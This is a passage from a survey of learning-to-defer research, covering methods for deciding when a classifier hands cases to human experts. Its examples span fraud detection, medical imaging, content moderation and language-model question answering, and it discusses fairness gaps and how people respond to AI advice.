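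Missing a fraud usually costs more than raising a false alarm, so the method also weights each training case by the cost of getting it wrong. Alves and colleagues tested it on a public dataset of a million synthetic bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model raised alerts, and the system divided these among the classifier and nine simulated analysts, whose error rates depended on the details of each application. The comparison method used the one-vs-all loss and sent an alert to the next-best analyst when the first choice had reached capacity.

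The new method was significantly better in five of six scenarios, which differed in alert rates and costs, and it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment. False alarms had the lowest cost in that scenario, and the model of the analysts was worse than chance at ranking how likely they were to be right.

This method doesn't need every expert's decision on every case, and it can accept new capacity limits each day without retraining. It still assumes that outcomes are known. Its training data also came from alerts assigned to analysts at random, which avoids the problem of skewed records that Leitão and colleagues had raised. Fixed quotas don't capture how long a case waits, which matters in the queues of human moderators. Alves and colleagues warn that the best analyst may get the hardest cases and so look worse in performance reviews.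 They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would also provide better data for retraining.

### Learning from incomplete expert records

In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) handle missing expert decisions and workload limits in the same optimisation. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, describe the method as an application of expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that here alternates between estimating the missing decisions from the current model and refitting the model to those estimates. Training no longer needs a complete record of expert decisions, but the estimates can still be poor for kinds of cases that experts have rarely or never reviewed.

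A developer who can still collect expert decisions can choose which ones to request. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) start with a fixed classifier and a set of candidate rules for choosing an expert. For each labelled case, the algorithm picks one expert at random. It is more likely to query that expert if the remaining candidate rules disagree about how well the expert suits the case. An answer that had a one-in-five chance of being collected counts five times, so the estimated losses are correct on average. The algorithm then discards rules that do clearly worse than the best one.

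On ten public datasets, this method needed fewer than 40% of the queries to match the accuracy of querying every expert. Part of the saving comes from asking at most one expert per case, which already halves the number of queries when there are two experts. Each simulated expert was always right on one class and guessed on the rest. The method doesn't need a complete record, but it assumes that the true labels are known and that any expert will answer whenever asked, which suits expensive AI models better than busy analysts.

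Bary and colleagues avoid deferral training by applying conformal prediction to an existing classifier. This turns the classifier's output into a set of plausible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one label, the system accepts it. If it has several, such as "cat" and "dog", the system sends the case to the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart.

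They compared this with the losses of Verma and colleagues on HAM10000, a set of 10,000 skin images, using nine simulated experts. With one of the three classifiers, the conformal method reached 89.58% accuracy from 840 labels per expert. The best method trained with those losses reached 89.15% from 8,000 labels per expert, but it deferred only 15% of cases, compared with 39% for the conformal method. On CIFAR-10 images, with the same classifier, the conformal method was slightly less accurate (99.22% against 99.62%), but it used 1,500 labels per expert instead of 50,000 and deferred about half as often.

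Bary and colleagues report that their method needs up to 91.3% fewer expert labels than a competing method that trains its classifier from scratch. Their figures imply a saving of about 87% if the competing method also starts from an existing classifier.

Developers can add or remove experts without retraining anything, as long as each new expert labels a small test set. But the method assumes that an expert is equally good on all cases with the same label. It would therefore miss that the doctor in the 2018 example is bad at detecting one type of melanoma. The method also decides whether to defer based only on the classifier's uncertainty, as rejection learning does, and uses the experts' records only to choose who gets the case. The developer can, however, tune the uncertainty setting for system accuracy.

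### New experts and changing ones

*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor and colleagues, 2024) addressed deferring to experts who weren't in the training data. The system receives a few of the new expert's past decisions with the true labels, and a network condenses them into a list of numbers that describes the expert. The deferral score depends on both this description and the case. The rest of the loss is the same as in 2020. The network is trained across many experts, so it learns how a short record relates to reliability on new cases.

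That training still needs a large number of decisions from many people. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* reduces this need by predicting from a few examples which cases each expert would get right, then training on these artificial decisions. With more examples, the results quickly approached those from complete records.

The test used ten simulated experts, each always right on about 80% of the classes and always wrong on the others. Even the smallest samples had two examples per class, and one is enough to show whether such an expert knows a class. Real experts would be much harder to characterise. Both methods allow the expert in use to differ from the one in training, but neither is designed to track an expert whose skill changes over time.

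*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets both the available experts and their reliability change from one decision to the next. The system learns as it works, but it finds out only whether the option it chose was right. To learn about the others, it sometimes picks an option at random, which would be hard to justify in medicine. Under certain conditions, its total shortfall compared with the best fixed rule grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T decisions. The upper limit on the average shortfall per decision is therefore ten times lower after a million decisions than after a thousand.

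This approach doesn't need a complete record of expert decisions or a fixed team. But it assumes that the system learns whether each chosen decision was right, and a shop never learns this about purchases it declines. The guarantee also covers only linear scoring rules.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) addressed changes in an expert's performance within a working day or week. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Their system is a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. It receives the current case and whether the expert was right on the most recent deferred case with a known outcome. During training, it receives the expert's correctness on every previous case.

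Mou and colleagues simulated the experts in their main tests. On CIFAR-10, three simulated experts followed the rising and falling accuracy of real annotators over 50 images. Taking time into account raised system accuracy from 90.38% to 93.70%, from 91.51% to 93.66% and from 93.93% to 94.84%. On chest X-rays, the simulated expert followed a pattern from a study of tired radiologists, which the researchers exaggerated to make the methods easier to tell apart. Hate-speech detection also improved by about one percentage point.

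Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from learning when the expert tends to be tired, rather than from feedback on whether the expert's recent answers were correct. A version without this feedback lost at most 0.36 percentage points. A simpler system with a separate deferral score for each position in the sequence did about as well as the recurrent network. Feedback mattered more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it still added at most 0.58 points in the reported tests.

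The researchers also replayed 200 recorded answers from each of the three annotators. The gains were similar, though for one annotator the sample was too small to rule out chance. The method no longer assumes constant reliability, but it still assumes a single expert and needs a decision on every training case. If it rarely defers, it has little chance to detect that the expert's reliability has recovered. Mou and colleagues write that tests with real clinicians or moderators are necessary before any high-stakes use.

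## Tests in medicine, content moderation and studies with people

Researchers have tried deferral on medical images, patient records and social media posts, but usually with a simulated expert or one they assume is never wrong. The 2018 loss rarely appears in this work. One exception is Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar's (2020) method for training models that complement people. According to Mozannar and Sontag, it trains with this mixture-of-experts loss but then uses Raghu and colleagues' confidence comparison to decide who takes each case.

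### Chest X-rays, patient records and liver scans

Mozannar and Sontag tested their 2020 loss on CheXpert, a set of over 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The task was to detect five conditions, including an enlarged heart and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In the main test, they used a simulated expert that was always right if the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, and right 70% of the time otherwise. They reasoned that a patient with such a device may have a medical history that a real radiologist would know about.

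They compared the 2020 loss with confidence comparison and with the 2018 threshold method, which uses only the classifier's confidence. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the system ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. At the best deferral rate for each method, the 2020 loss beat confidence comparison by 0.016 to 0.043, depending on the condition, and the threshold method by roughly twice as much.

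Because most patients don't have a given condition, the classifier was very confident in its negative answers, and the threshold method never deferred them. When the classifier missed an illness, no expert got the chance to catch it.

When the simulated expert had a 70% chance of being right on every X-ray, confidence comparison and the threshold method did equally well. This fits the 2018 theorem, since only the classifier's confidence matters if the expert is equally reliable on every case. The larger gains came from experts whose accuracy varied a lot depending on something visible in the image, a pattern that a rejector can learn fairly easily. It may be much harder to learn where a real radiologist is less accurate.

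In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) had no expert decisions because few public datasets contain diagnoses from several experts. They gave deferral a constant penalty instead. This makes their method a form of rejection learning, although they trained it with a version of the 2020 loss.

The method starts with 50 networks that learn the same diagnostic task from different random starting points. If the networks disagree about a patient, the diagnosis is uncertain. A second network receives all 50 outputs and two measures of uncertainty, and either gives a diagnosis or defers. The researchers compared this method with an ordinary deferral network at equal F1 scores. The F1 score combines the share of positive diagnoses that are correct with the share of ill patients that the system finds.

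| Diagnosis | F1 score on kept patients | Deferred by ordinary method | Deferred by uncertainty-aware method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.96 | 69% | 36% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.84 | 75% | 51% |
| Heart attack | 0.88 | 55% | 38% |
| Any other serious illness | 0.82 | 54% | 49% |

The last row reports results on the Heritage Health records from the 2018 experiments and shows the smallest improvement. The researchers suspect that the small network they used for this task left less uncertainty to exploit.

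These F1 scores cover only the patients whom the system kept. The new method sends fewer patients to doctors, but the test doesn't measure how well doctors would diagnose those patients. The researchers also report an overall score, which assumes that doctors diagnose every deferred patient correctly. Methods with equal F1 scores can still differ in important ways. For pneumothorax, the ordinary method identified only 42% of the ill patients it kept, while the uncertainty-aware method identified 85%.

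*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses real radiologists' decisions in a system that estimates the stage of liver fibrosis, or scarring, from a CT scan. The system uses the model's confidence scores to decide whether to accept the model's answer or the one in the radiologist's report. It shares the 2018 paper's idea of deferring to an expert but doesn't use that paper's loss function. Tissue from biopsies or operations showed the true stage.

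The table gives the results for three hospital test sets. A case counts as improved if the radiologist's answer was correct or closer to the true stage than the model's. The last three columns give the Obuchowski index, which measures how well a method separates the stages, where 1 is perfect.

| Test set | Patients | Deferred | Improved | Model alone | Reports alone | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
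| Changchun | 192 | 36 | 23 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Lanzhou | 99 | 26 | 19 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Chengdu | 50 | 4 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Deferral usually helped when the system used it, but the evidence for complementarity is weak. The system beat the better of the model and the reports by at most 0.01, and the confidence intervals overlap. The practical benefit is saving radiologists' time, since the model handled 74% to 92% of patients. The reports were standalone readings, so they can't show how a radiologist would read a scan after learning that the system was unsure.

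### Hate speech and what became of the fairness aim

Mozannar and Sontag also tested deferral on 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They again simulated the expert, setting its accuracy separately for tweets that a language model classed as African-American English and for all other tweets. In one version, the expert gave the right label for 90% of tweets in both groups and guessed on the rest. In another, it gave the right label for 90% of tweets in African-American English but only 75% of other tweets, and again guessed on the rest.

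The 2020 loss and confidence comparison gave similar accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag also measured false positive rates, the share of harmless tweets flagged as hateful or offensive, for tweets in African-American English and for other tweets. The racial gap between these rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert who was equally good on both groups. When confidence comparison combined the two, the gap rose to 0.449.

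Adding a nearly fair expert can double the gap because the classifier and the expert decide different tweets, so the system's gap needn't lie between theirs. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 30 of 100 harmless tweets in African-American English and 10 of 100 other harmless tweets, a gap of 20 percentage points. If it is confident about the 30 but unsure about the 10, only the 10 go to the expert. The expert clears 9 of them, and the gap grows to 29 points, even though the expert has only corrected mistakes.

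The opposite can also happen. The expert who was worse on other tweets had a larger gap, 0.084, but the combined system's gap fell to 0.151. This may be partly because the expert wrongly flagged more of the other tweets, which narrows the gap without helping anyone.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel had designed their fairness penalty to address this problem by applying it to the whole system's final decisions. Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 loss has no such penalty, and training with it did not produce a significantly smaller racial gap than confidence comparison did. Mozannar and Sontag suggested that fairness constraints would be easier to add to their approach because the classifier can adapt, but they left this for others to try.

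In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues included an optional constraint that requires the system to have the same error rate for every demographic group. This is weaker than the equalized odds criterion used in 2018. Suppose each group writes 100 posts, half of them harmless, and the system makes 10 mistakes per group. If it wrongly flags 10 harmless posts from one group and misses 10 harmful posts from the other, the error rates are equal, but the false positive rate is 20% for the first group and 0% for the second. The constraint is part of the exact method for linear models, which becomes too slow on large datasets.

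Fairness was originally the main purpose of learning to defer, but later work had treated it as optional, apart from studies such as that of Keswani and colleagues on teams of experts. The hate-speech result suggests that this was a mistake, at least for moderation. Neither accuracy nor separate checks of the classifier and the expert revealed the problem.

### Review queues for posts and AI answers

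Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month in spring 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, according to Lykouris and Weng (2024), *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. That is about four million posts per reviewer a month. Workload limits like those in the fraud example cap how many cases each person gets, but a moderation system also has to account for how long each post waits.

In Lykouris and Weng's model, the software first decides whether to leave a new post up or remove it, and whether to add it to a review queue. When a reviewer is free, the software picks the next post from the queue, and the reviewer's verdict replaces the software's decision. Until then, a harmful post that the software left up keeps doing harm, and a harmless post that it removed stays hidden.

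Platforms typically send a post to reviewers if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng point out that this rule ignores the length of the review queue. It also relies on the average harmfulness of similar posts, which can be misleading. A type of post that is usually mild but occasionally terrible may need review more than a type that is always slightly more harmful than allowed.

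Their rule admits a post to the queue if

weight × expected loss per period without review × lifetime ≥ number of similar posts waiting

where the lifetime is how long people will go on viewing the post. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 per period. If half the posts of some type are harmful, the expected loss without review is 0.5. If 95% are harmful, the software removes them all and the expected loss is only 0.05. With a lifetime of 500 periods and a weight of 0.03, the left side is 7.5 for the first type and 0.75 for the second. The system therefore queues posts of the first type when seven or fewer are waiting, and posts of the second type only when none are.

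Lykouris and Weng compare the average loss with that of an idealised plan that also has limited reviewers. If the platform relies only on software or sends everything to reviewers, the extra loss can grow in proportion to how long posts stay relevant. Under their rule, it grows at most with the square root of that time, so if posts stay relevant for a hundred times as long, the upper limit on the extra loss is only ten times higher.

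The software also has to learn how harmful each type of post is. This creates a version of the selective labels problem, because only reviewed posts get labels, and only after their time in the queue. Lykouris and Weng simulated 100,000 periods with two types of post. A standard learning algorithm, which judged each post only by the benefit of reviewing that post, never sent any of the second type for review because the queue for the first type was always longer, so it never learned that 95% of the second type were harmful.

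Their solution is to send some posts to reviewers mainly to learn from their labels, even when the review itself isn't worth the delay. These posts go to the front of the queue, but only one can be there at a time, so that learning doesn't take too much of the reviewers' time.

Lykouris and Weng tested their model in simulations. Because its reviewers never make mistakes, the problem is closer to rejection learning than to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel's 2018 proposal, except that the penalty for rejecting a case varies with the length of the queue. Lykouris and Weng list reviewers with different skills as an open question.

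*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to language models. Its experts are also always right, and the queue is simulated. The language model isn't retrained. It answers each question 20 times, and the system counts how many of those answers agree with its chosen answer. The system then either gives the chosen answer to the user or sends the question to the experts.

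In their tests, the researchers set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert's answer, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. If experts answered immediately, deferring would be worthwhile whenever the model was less than 75% likely to be right. In the main tests, the experts had only a 35% chance of completing a question in each round. By the researchers' formula, this lowers the cut-off to at most about 69%, and it falls further as the queue grows.

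The model's accuracy at each level of agreement isn't known in advance. If the system relied on the average accuracy so far, a few lucky answers could make it stop deferring at a given level, and it would then never get the labels needed to correct its estimate. The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose therefore starts by treating the model as always wrong, and relies on it more only as experts confirm its answers.

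The researchers tested this with small Qwen language models over 100,000 questions. On two sets of maths problems, treating the agreement among a model's 20 answers as the probability of being right was competitive with their main algorithm. On medical exam questions, agreement was a poor guide. Even when all 20 answers matched, one model was right 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. Treating agreement as accuracy on these questions led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as using the best version of the learning algorithm.

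### Deferral compared with advice

Mozannar and colleagues argue for deferral partly because decision support, where the person sees the model's advice and makes every decision, often goes wrong. They cite studies in which people relied too much on the AI when it was wrong, and note that people with AI advice rarely do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. With deferral, either the model or the person decides each case, so the model can't mislead the person.

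Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, developed a theory of when AI advice does harm. The benefit of advice is the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus the loss from using the advice badly. They focus on correlation neglect, a common error in which people treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence when it is partly based on the same information as their own.

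Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have a disease before testing, and a positive test raises the odds to three to one. A doctor who sees the result should put the probability of disease at 75%. If an AI that has seen only the same test also reports odds of three to one, the doctor has learned nothing new. But a doctor who treats the two opinions as independent will multiply the odds, get nine to one, and put the probability at 90%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 80%, the doctor will wrongly treat the patient, even though the AI's advice was correct.

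In their model, advice from a weak AI can make people's decisions worse when the information available to the person and the AI overlaps moderately. When the overlap is large, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. Both results support deferral. When the overlap is small, however, even people who make this error benefit from advice, and a system that only defers withholds useful information from them. The case for deferral is therefore strongest when the person and the model have much the same information, whereas the 2018 paper emphasised cases where the expert has information that the model lacks.

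Amin and colleagues also point out that learning-to-defer methods treat the person's way of deciding as fixed. But even without seeing a prediction, a person given a deferred case can infer that the system left the decision to them. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues (2022), which found that telling people that the AI had deferred, without showing them its prediction, could improve their performance.

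This supports deferring cases to people, but it is a problem for how these systems learn. Suppose a model is right on 75% of a group of cases, and records show that doctors are right on 70%. The system will keep these cases. If doctors are right on 80% when they know the system has deferred, it should hand the cases over, but it can't learn this from records of ordinary work.

Gao and colleagues therefore let the system choose the message. For each case, it decides whether to ask the person, what to show them (such as a confidence score or a warning), and how to combine their answer with the model's. The 2018 system is the special case in which the message never changes and the person's answer is always final. Their method learns from past interactions how people respond to each kind of message, and it can adjust to a new cost of asking people without retraining.

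They tested it in three settings, and it matched or outperformed the methods they compared it with. One setting used human answers from a simulator fitted to real interactions, another used recorded interactions between radiologists and AI, and the third involved predicting house prices. Their approach needs data on how people respond to the different messages, which is even harder to collect than the expert decisions that the NeurIPS reviewers worried about in 2018.

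In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people worked directly with language models that had not been trained to defer. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the pair succeeded if either figure reached the target. On each turn, the model could move its own figure, ask the person to move and recommend a direction, or hand over the move without a recommendation.

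Three of the four models could solve almost every maze alone. They involved the person in about 80% of their first decisions when the person's figure was two steps closer to the target, and almost never when it wasn't. The weakest model solved only 22% of mazes alone, and how often it involved the person depended little on who was closer.

Whenever a model handed its first move to a person, it also gave a recommendation. This brings back the risk that people will rely too much on the model's advice, which Mozannar and colleagues wanted deferral to avoid. The experiment can't show how serious the risk is, because all four participants had helped write the paper.
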